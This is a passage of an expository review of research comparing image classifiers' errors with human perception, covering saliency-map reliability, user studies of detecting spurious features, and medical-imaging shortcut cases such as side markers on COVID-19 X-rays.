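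Error consistency between people and models depends on how difficult the images are, so a single figure leaves out a good deal. Both are nearly always right on clear images, which leaves few errors to compare. When images are too damaged to recognize, people guess and do not agree even with one another.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore sorted 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how hard people found them. They converted each accuracy *a* to a logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and measured how far each distortion's mean logit was from the mean for undistorted pictures, in standard deviations of the undistorted scores. For example, if undistorted pictures have a mean logit of 3 (95% accuracy) with a standard deviation of 0.5, a distortion that lowers the mean to 1 (73%) scores −4. They then used a statistical clustering method to divide the conditions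 into four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. People performed at chance level in the extreme group, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with models.

Besides error consistency, they measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong. This matters because two observers can both misidentify a blurred vase, one as a bottle and the other as a lamp. They scored each model relative to a human baseline by averaging the two measures and dividing by the agreement between people.

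Models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP, were consistently among those that agreed most with people, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on mildly damaged pictures, but less on badly damaged ones. A model's ranking on mild blur is therefore a poor guide to its ranking on heavy blur, and an audit should report the two separately.

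The model families date from 2022 or earlier, and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, which is convolutional. Only four people judged each condition, so the human baseline is less certain than a single curve suggests. I would put more weight on the gap between people and models, which appeared under nearly all distortions, than on how the model families ranked.

### Which label replaces which

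Mistakes between two classes can also be more common in one direction than the other. A classifier may label many damaged pictures of dogs "cat" but rarely label a cat "dog", much as people find a robin more like a bird than a bird like a robin. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured this asymmetry with tables of confusions. If *C*ᵢⱼ is the share of pictures of class *i* that an observer labels *j*, the asymmetry between the two classes is |*C*ᵢⱼ − *C*ⱼᵢ|. With 16 classes, there are 120 pairs.

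The data came from about 83,000 human trials and from networks that judged the same kinds of distorted pictures. People's confusions were one-sided in 71% of pairs, but by only 4 percentage points on average. The networks' confusions were one-sided in 54% of pairs, by 14 points on average. People's one-sided errors were thus small and spread over many pairs, whereas the networks tended to give distorted pictures one of a few labels. Three ordinary convolutional networks differed from people in this way even though their accuracy was not significantly different from people's.

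Training on distorted pictures reduced average one-sidedness to the human range in some networks but did not reproduce the human pattern. In the networks trained on a single distortion or on a mixture of noises, the average fell to 3 points or less, at or below the human value, but the share of one-sided pairs stayed at 50% and 58%.

A pair counts as one-sided if *C*ᵢⱼ and *C*ⱼᵢ differ at all, so a table with more responses or more errors will tend to have more one-sided pairs. Part of the human figure may therefore come from how the researchers pooled the data. They also tested 15 newer networks, including vision transformers, but only on a single overall index. All the families were more one-sided than people.

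Auditors can use a model's tendency to give certain wrong labels without any theory of vision. If a classifier labels many kinds of unclear pictures "bottle", reviewers should check its "bottle" labels more often than the overall error rate would suggest.

### Pictures with two good answers

When a picture fits two labels equally well, neither answer is a mistake, but observers can still differ in where they switch from one label to the other. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) built pictures between a duck and a rabbit. They mixed the model CLIP's numerical codes for the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit", and had an image generator draw a picture from each mixture. The mixing ratio *α* ran from 0.3 to 0.7, where 0 is pure duck and 1 is pure rabbit. They used six settings for how strictly the generator followed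 the mixture and made ten pictures for each combination of ratio and setting, 300 in total.

People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture. For eight ImageNet classifiers, the researchers added up the probabilities of the duck labels and of the rabbit labels, and used the balance to simulate choices. They then fitted the same curve to both:

$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha - \alpha_0)}}$$

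Here *α*₀ is the mixture at which the observer is equally likely to give either answer, and *β* measures how sharply the answers change around that mixture. An observer with an *α*₀ of 0.4 says "rabbit" half the time when the mixture is 60% duck.

People's category boundary was closer to the midpoint than the classifiers' boundaries, which were shifted so that the classifiers labelled images "rabbit" too readily. Most classifiers also switched between labels more sharply than people did. Convolutional networks, vision transformers and a network modelled on the brain gave similar results. The difference between people and classifiers was similar but smaller with elephants and rabbits.

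The midpoint depends on how CLIP represents two phrases and on what the generator draws, so it is not a correct answer. The finding that people and classifiers differ is therefore safer than the finding that people are less biased. The classifiers' boundary also depends on which ImageNet labels count as ducks or rabbits, which is the merging problem described earlier. The classifiers' sharper switch matters to auditors because a classifier may assign a label with near-certainty to a picture that careful reviewers would disagree about.

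### Training models to use what people use

If models rely on the wrong things, researchers can try to train them to rely on the right ones. Fel and colleagues did this with a method they call the neural harmoniser, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss when the network's gradient map differs from the ClickMe map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2 \sum_k \theta_k^2$$

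*g* is the network's map and *ϕ* is the human map. *P*ᵢ shrinks a map to a coarser scale, *z* rescales it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign means that only positive values are kept, which mark the regions of above-average importance. The last two terms are the ordinary loss for the correct label and a penalty on large weights. Pictures without a human map contribute only these two terms.

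Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's agreement with people's maps from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. The higher agreement is partly due to the training, which rewards the same kind of map that the score measures. The masking experiment is better evidence, because the training did not reward the network for matching how people's accuracy rises as more pixels become visible. The harmonised transformer still came closer to the human pattern than the ordinary one did.

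Redgrave and Czajka, whose detection study appears above, used human salience in the opposite way. Adversarial training normally perturbs the whole picture, which discourages the network from using fragile patterns anywhere. Their method leaves the salient pixels unperturbed, so that the network can still learn fragile patterns there. The salient pixels come either from human outlines of the object or from a trained network's gradient. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on 200 species of birds, with attacks free to change any pixel:

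| Training | Unaltered | 1 level | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Friendly adversarial (no salience map) | 53.2% | 44.0% | 20.9% | 5.6% |
| Human outlines spared | 52.3% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Computed salient pixels spared | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |

Sparing the bird clearly improves on standard adversarial training. But friendly adversarial training, which uses the mildest perturbations that still cause a mistake, does slightly better in every column without any information about what people find important, so the gain may come from weakening the attack during training rather than from the human outlines. The computed maps gave the best accuracy on unaltered pictures. They also included things outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, which is the sort of cue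 a reviewer would reject.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., *Nature*, 2025) compares people and models by similarity judgements instead of image regions. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate people's judgements of which pictures are alike. They then used it to fine-tune large pretrained vision models so that the models' internal activations would reflect both fine distinctions, as between two breeds of dog, and coarse ones, as between animals and vehicles. The fine-tuned models matched people's similarity judgements better and also did better on a range of other tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Doing better on unfamiliar pictures does not mean that a model will resist perturbations chosen to cause the worst errors.

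### Whether agreement brings robustness

The harmoniser's formula gives a reason for doubt, because the step *z* removes the overall scale of the map. A network whose score is 100 times as sensitive to every pixel therefore has the same penalty. However, the overall size of the gradient determines how far a small perturbation can move the score. The penalty can shift a network's sensitivity towards the parts that people use, but it does not directly reduce the network's overall sensitivity.

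In practice, harmonised networks became harder to attack. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), from the same group at Brown University, attacked 283 networks. They recorded the size of the smallest successful perturbation they found for each network and how well its pattern matched the ClickMe map. More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but the perturbations fell less on the parts that people consider important (−0.53). The average correlation between perturbation and human map was −0.15 for the most accurate network (89.57% accuracy) and 0.38 for MixNet-L (78.98%).

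Harmonised networks needed larger perturbations to fool them and also matched people more closely. Fooling a harmonised ResNet-50 took an average perturbation of 14.69 on the study's scale, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on it concentrated on features such as a monkey's face.

Linsley and colleagues argue that an attack on the features people use will disturb people too, making it easier to notice and less effective. They did not test this prediction by showing people the attacked pictures. It is also not entirely reassuring, because if people misread the altered face too, a reviewer can no longer correct the classifier, as with the deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues. The attack ran for only three steps, and a longer search might find smaller perturbations, so the reported sizes are best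 read as upper limits.

Results with a stronger attack, AutoAttack, are less encouraging. Hoak and colleagues used it on 118 models and compared their robustness with their scores on 106 benchmarks of how well models match brain recordings, match human behaviour or perform vision tasks. They used very small attack budgets of a quarter, a half and one level so that ordinary models would still differ in robustness. The average score for matching brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. The average score for matching human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and was not significantly related to robustness at the other two.

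Some individual benchmarks correlated much more strongly with how hard models are to attack, especially those that test responses to texture or the choice of shape over texture. Hoak and colleagues describe these at one point as measuring a preference for texture, but a high score on the cue-conflict tests means a preference for shape. The evidence is a correlation across models, so something else, such as the way certain models were trained, could make them both more reliant on shape and harder to attack. Showing that reliance on shape itself helps would require changing it while holding the rest of the training fixed.

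Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven networks that imitate early visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. Earlier studies reported that such networks were more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that those studies overestimated robustness by using weaker attacks. An auditor who receives a "human-aligned" classifier should therefore ask for results from a strong attack, even if the classifier's maps look sensible.

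## User studies of people trying to find a model's faults

An auditor uses the labels a model gives, and often saliency maps, to decide whether the model has a fault. One common fault is reliance on a spurious feature, a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. A model with this fault can still have high accuracy, because the test images often contain the same pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

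To test whether people can find a model's faults, researchers deliberately build a fault into a model and ask people whether the model is fit for use. Many of these studies give people saliency maps, so it matters what the maps compute.

### How a gradient map works

The simplest saliency map, introduced in the first section, shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. For an image *x* and the score *S* of one label, usually its logit, the map is

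$$E(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|$$

For a colour picture, the software commonly keeps the largest of each pixel's three entries and shows it as brightness.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) explains the gradient with a model that has two inputs and the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂). If the weights are 3 and 1, the first input is three times as bright as the second on the map, even in an image where its value is 0 and it adds nothing to the score. A gradient map therefore shows how fast the score would change as each pixel changes, not how much each pixel contributed to it. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives the contribution in this simple model, but then a pixel with the value 0 never shows up.

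Gradients also vanish where a score has levelled off. Recall the photograph with two identical vases. Suppose *a* and *b* measure how much of each vase is visible, from 0 to 1, and the score is the smaller of *a* + *b* and 1. With both vases in full view, a small change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0 and the map is blank. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real one:

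$$E_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar{x} + t\,(x - \bar{x})\Big)\, dt$$

Here *x̄* is the baseline, the subscript *i* denotes one pixel, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. Along the path, *a* and *b* rise together, and the score rises with them until both reach 0.5. Each vase therefore receives 0.5, and the two shares add up to the total rise in the score.

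SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarse map of regions.

### Maps that survive random weights

A map meant to explain what a network has learned should change if someone destroys that learning. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working down, and recomputing the map after each step. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same throughout.

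With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco, a small bird, stayed visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the model's layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar to the original. But when they took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone looking only at brightness would have missed this change, because the method multiplies by the input, which copies the picture into the map.

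In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This taught it nothing that carries over to new images. Its guided backpropagation map still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake its integrated gradients map for a legitimate one. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, also produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

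These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the 2018 randomisation test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained and a random network may both highlight the bird because the image contains little else. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it helps a person find a fault.

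### Approving a model that looks at the background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested both the maps and the people using them. They first trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. All 15 kinds of map they tried gave weight to the background.

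Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and one kind of map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table shows the median ratings.

| Map | Sound model | Model that relies on the background |
|---|---|---|
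| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps clearly had some effect. For each kind of map, most participants noticed that it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But ratings for the faulty model varied widely, and some participants still recommended it. The researchers conclude that participants rejected this model less convincingly than models with other faults.

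Participants also rejected a model with another of those faults, a training set with some wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions rather than its maps. An auditor can't rely on wrong predictions to reveal a shortcut, because a model that has learned one is usually right as long as the shortcut is in the picture.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blur

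Participants in the 2020 study could see the fault as a highlighted background on the map. An auditor may not know what to look for, and the test images may not contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming dog breeds.

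The researchers built in the faults by altering all the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays, this was the pre-puberty class, and the alteration was a small "MGH" hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. A network trained on these images can identify that class by detecting the alteration.

To confirm that the fault had taken hold, they measured a spurious score. If *j* is the altered class, *x* an image without the mark, *x*⁺ the same image with the mark added, and *ŷ* the model's label, then

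$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

If a model gives 200 X-rays some label other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 180 of those labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every mark.

They then measured how alike different maps were, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

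| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty model on a blurred image, and an ideal map that marks only the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and the ideal map for the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
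| Faulty and sound models on the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight a tag fairly well but barely show a blur. They also highlight the tag when the model does not use it. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map for the tag (0.76) than the faulty model's (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Guided backpropagation had failed the 2018 test but did best in the first row, perhaps because a tag has sharp edges.

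The last row covers an auditor who has only untagged images. Three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the faulty and the sound model, but that helps only an auditor who also has a sound model to compare. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a classifier of sheep and cows whose training images included a planted red patch. The classifier labeled a sheep without a patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that photograph could not show why, since the patch was not in it. The paper's method finds the training images that most influenced the error and marks the pixels responsible, which in this case were the patch.

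### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. They randomly assigned people to two groups and told only one group which spurious features the model might use. About half of the 200 had trained a model before, and 51 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners.

Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested an explanation that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction, and a concept method called TCAV. The concept method works as follows:

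1. Collect pictures that contain a concept, such as a tag, and pictures that do not.
2. Record the network's activations for both sets at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. Its weights give a direction that stands for "tag".
3. For images of a given class, calculate whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the score for the class.

The user sees a bar for each concept. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

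| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No unwarned group rejected the faulty model. Those who saw an explanation rated it lower than the control group did, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale. A company that launches a model unless someone objects would have launched this one. Among the warned groups, only the one with the concept method gave the faulty model a median below 3, and that method worked only for visible features. The warning alone did not help, since warned people who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a higher median than the sound one.

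The concept method probably did best because it gave the answer in words. A person who knows that tags are a risk can easily interpret a tall bar labelled "tag". But someone has to think of the tag first to collect the pictures for step 1. When the team compared only the clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the faulty and sound models looked alike.

The team also tried ACE, which looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

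### When an explanation wins people over

An explanation can also make a wrong answer look right. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked a ResNet-101 on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, which reduced its accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed people each altered photograph with the network's new label and asked whether the label was relevant to the image. Five people judged each photograph, and the label counted as accepted if at least four said yes.

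People accepted 22.01% of the new labels. The attack had changed the answer on 69.35% of all the photographs (77.31 − 7.96), so counting the accepted labels as correct lowers the error rate from 92.04% to

$$92.04 - 0.2201 \times 69.35 = 76.78\%.$$

Many of these labels described something in the picture. In one example, the label for a jeep with a red cross on it became "ambulance". People were even more lenient towards the network's ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs. They accepted about 58% of the labels that ImageNet counts as wrong, which cut the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47% under the same rule. ImageNet photographs often show several things but have only one official label, and people were asked whether a label was relevant, not whether it was the best one.

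Another round used LIME, which divides a picture into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the network's scores to estimate how much each segment matters. People saw only the eight most important segments and accepted 30.80% of the labels.

Stock and Cisse count this as a benefit because it softens the attack's effect on the user. That is fair when the explanation pointed out something really in the scene, such as a tripod. In other cases, the explanation hid the rest of the photograph, which contained the evidence against the model's answer, and the ambiguity led people to accept doubtful answers such as "torch" or "honeycomb". The study does not separate the two kinds of case, so the rise of nearly nine points can't be read as an improvement in people's judgement.

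*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions from examples. Participants who received uninformative explanations during this training predicted the decisions less accurately than those who received none.

### Explanations in words

Vision-language models can answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in writing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations from text-only models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their preregistered experiment with 308 people, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the model gave sources.

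The effect extends beyond laypeople and text. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), clinical experts relied far too much on an AI system's advice when it came with a written explanation. Written explanations could help when the experts also had a saliency map.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied people who cannot see the picture at all, as when a blind person asks a model about a photograph. In their example, a model wrongly concludes that a photograph shows noon. It cites the lighting and a clock on a building but never mentions the time on the clock. The team attached two scores to such explanations:

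- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that hold up. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions and answers them with the picture in view. Here the score was 0.50.
- Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A language model rated the support at 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" and 0.01 for "morning", which gives 0.98/1.71 = 0.57.

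Participants judged whether the model's answer was right without seeing the picture. Showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and made them 15.4 points less likely to believe a wrong answer.

The improvement came from a check against the picture, something the participants could not do themselves. But on questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs, the combined score was on average 0.08 lower for GPT-4o's correct answers than for its wrong ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o was also checking its own explanations for these questions, so it may have repeated its mistakes.

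### One feature in many pictures

People do better when someone shows them a single pattern and asks whether it belongs to the object. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, set up the task this way for 232 ImageNet classes. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and looked at its second-to-last layer, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers that the authors call neural features. The importance of feature *j* for class *i* is its average contribution to that class's logit:

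$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \times w_{i,j}$$

where *r̄*ⱼ(*i*) is the feature's average value over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and *w* is the feature's weight in the final layer. A feature with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the logit on average.

For each class, they took the five most important features and showed each one to five online workers, who saw:

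- the five images that activated the feature most strongly
- heat maps of where in each image the feature responded
- versions of the images altered to amplify the feature
- a description and example photographs of the class

The amplified versions help when a heat map is ambiguous. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and amplifying the feature showed that it responded to the wires. The workers said whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and all five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

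Singla and Feizi then tested whether the answers held beyond the five images. For each spurious feature, they took the class's 65 training images that activated it most, and showed other workers the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers saw the same pattern in both sets.

The workers' answers don't prove that a given classifier uses the pattern, so the researchers added noise to one region at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise on the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. The researchers could therefore treat each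 of the workers' answers as a prediction and test it on a different network.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 features spurious, in 357 classes. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class, so mountains are spurious for "ski" but essential for "volcano". A spurious feature can also help identify an object, as a flame does when it hides the matchstick. Among 42 networks, those with the same accuracy on clean pictures could differ greatly in accuracy when noise covered everything except the object. Adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features.

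This kind of annotation is still useful for testing newer tools. *DEXTER* (2025) uses generated images and text to describe a classifier's features, and tests those descriptions against Salient ImageNet to see whether they identify the spurious ones. The 100 participants in its user study judged how well the explanations matched what the classifier attended to, which is easier than finding a fault nobody has pointed out.

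### A final layer short enough to read

Singla and Feizi looked at five features per class out of 2,048. If the other 2,043 matter, the five give a misleading picture of the model. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, dealt with this by changing the network. They kept all its earlier layers and fitted a new final layer with a penalty on the weights *β*:

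$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights. It pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones, so many weights become exactly zero, which the squared term doesn't achieve. The new layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.03% to 72.24%.

The ordinary network was 58.46% accurate with only the ten largest weights per class and 55.22% accurate with only the remaining weights, so an auditor who read just the top ten would have missed a great deal. The sparse network was 69.78% accurate with only the top ten and 10.84% accurate with only the rest.

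The researchers then tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. Online workers saw five randomly chosen features that the model used for some class, with their weights but without the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs fitted the features best. Their choices matched the model's ranking 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one; guessing would give 33%. Because the workers didn't know the class, they couldn't rely on what the object should look like.

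Next, workers looked for shortcuts. They saw pictures from two different classes that strongly activated the same feature, described what the pictures had in common, and said whether it was part of each object or its surroundings. Using two classes helps narrow down the feature, because five pictures of baseball players share caps, gloves and grass as well as a fence. The researchers then tested the answers by editing photographs by hand. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model predict "ballplayer", and adding water made it predict "snorkel". The edits changed the original network's prediction only in some cases, so an auditor who replaces the final layer has to repeat the test on the model that people will use.

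The method also helped with individual mistakes. In over 30% of the sparse model's errors, setting a single feature to zero restored the correct label. Workers who saw pictures of that feature, without the labels, said it was present in the misclassified photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

### Searching for a fault and judging a candidate

In Adebayo's 2022 study, unwarned participants had to think of the tag themselves. The workers in the two studies above only had to judge a pattern that the researchers had already picked out, using images chosen because they contained it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a similar task. Participants read an explanation of shortcuts that uses the example of wolves and snow, see the top ten image patches for each visual concept, and mark the concepts that do not focus on the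 right object.

Seeing many pictures of one pattern also makes saliency maps easier to interpret. In a single map, a bright patch around a drake could mean that the model is responding to the water, the reflection or the lower edge of the bird. If the patch is on the water in pictures of five drakes on five ponds, the model is much more likely to be responding to the water.

A worker can say that water is not part of a drake, but only the causal test run afterwards shows that the network loses accuracy when noise is added to the water. The spurious score similarly tests whether the network relies on a tag. An auditor can compute it without any map by pasting the suspected mark onto ordinary images and counting how many labels change, but someone must first suspect the mark.

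The feature-based studies do not establish that their designs solve the problem. The researchers did not plant faults in the models, so nobody knows how many spurious features the workers missed. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth most important features than among the top three, which suggests that a longer list would have contained others. A fairer comparison would give people the features of the faulty X-ray models, without warning them, and count how often they find the tag.

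All these methods also depend on patterns that people can see. Neither the maps nor the concept method revealed the blur, and Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals with no fixed place in the picture, such as a person's gender or race. They took their candidate features from an adversarially trained network because its features are easier for people to interpret, but such a network has learned to ignore faint patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. If an ordinary classifier recognises a vase by a faint texture in the glaze, that texture may never be among the candidates people judge.

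## Case reports from medical imaging

Medical imaging is a good place to see whether experts can notice what a model uses, because doctors read the same kinds of images as the classifiers. In several documented cases, networks used, or could have used, something other than the signs of disease that doctors look for. For each case, we can ask whether an expert could have seen the cue, whether researchers found it by looking or by testing on data, and whether it was a fault or real information about the patient.

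### X-ray markers that stood for COVID-19

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the next year, rebuilt such a network to find out what it had learned. They assembled one dataset in the usual way and a second from more similar sources:

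| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408, from figures in publications and other web sources | 112,120, from one hospital in the United States |
| II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

In both datasets, the positive and negative images come from different collections. Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Any systematic difference between the collections separates the two groups perfectly, so a network can score well without learning anything about lungs. Training a network to ignore an image's source can't help, because the network would also lose the disease label.

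The team measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The network did very well on new X-rays from the dataset it had trained on but lost half its performance on the other dataset, presumably meaning half the margin above 0.5, as in a fall from 1.0 to 0.75. Although all the images in dataset II came from one region, networks trained on it also did much worse on the other dataset.

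The size of the network did not explain the drop, since simpler networks showed it too. The outside hospitals may have labelled some patients as positive from a laboratory test when their X-rays showed nothing, but this would not fully explain the drop, which remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then made saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes marked the lungs but often marked the diaphragm, arrows, the image borders, or the letters that show the left or right side of the body. They also trained generative networks to turn a negative X-ray into a convincing positive one and back. The networks changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

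To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported *p*-values imply that only four of these raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

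Any radiologist can tell that a side marker has nothing to do with COVID-19, but one X-ray doesn't show that the style of marker differs between collections. The team saw the difference when it averaged all the images in each collection. Janizek warns that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems only become clear over many. The team detected the problem by testing on outside data, used the maps to identify a likely cause, and confirmed it by editing the images.

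Using the marker was clearly a fault, but other cues are harder to classify. DeGrave gives the example of a system that rates a patient as more likely to have COVID-19 because the patient appears elderly. The association is real, but the system would mislead a doctor who expects it to report signs in the lungs.

At least one of the networks under suspicion, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to the Allen School. It is unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research, but DeGrave thinks clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

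### Dark corners and pen marks on skin photographs

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. They used 6,017 close-up photographs of skin from a public collection and kept 200 of each kind for testing. The networks had an average AUC of 0.85. Earlier work had reported about 0.79 for dermatologists, though on different test images.

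The team examined some of the networks with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates how much each region of the image adds to the score, averaged over combinations of the other regions. With 20 regions, each has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 such combinations, so Kernel SHAP samples them, and two runs on the same image give slightly different maps.

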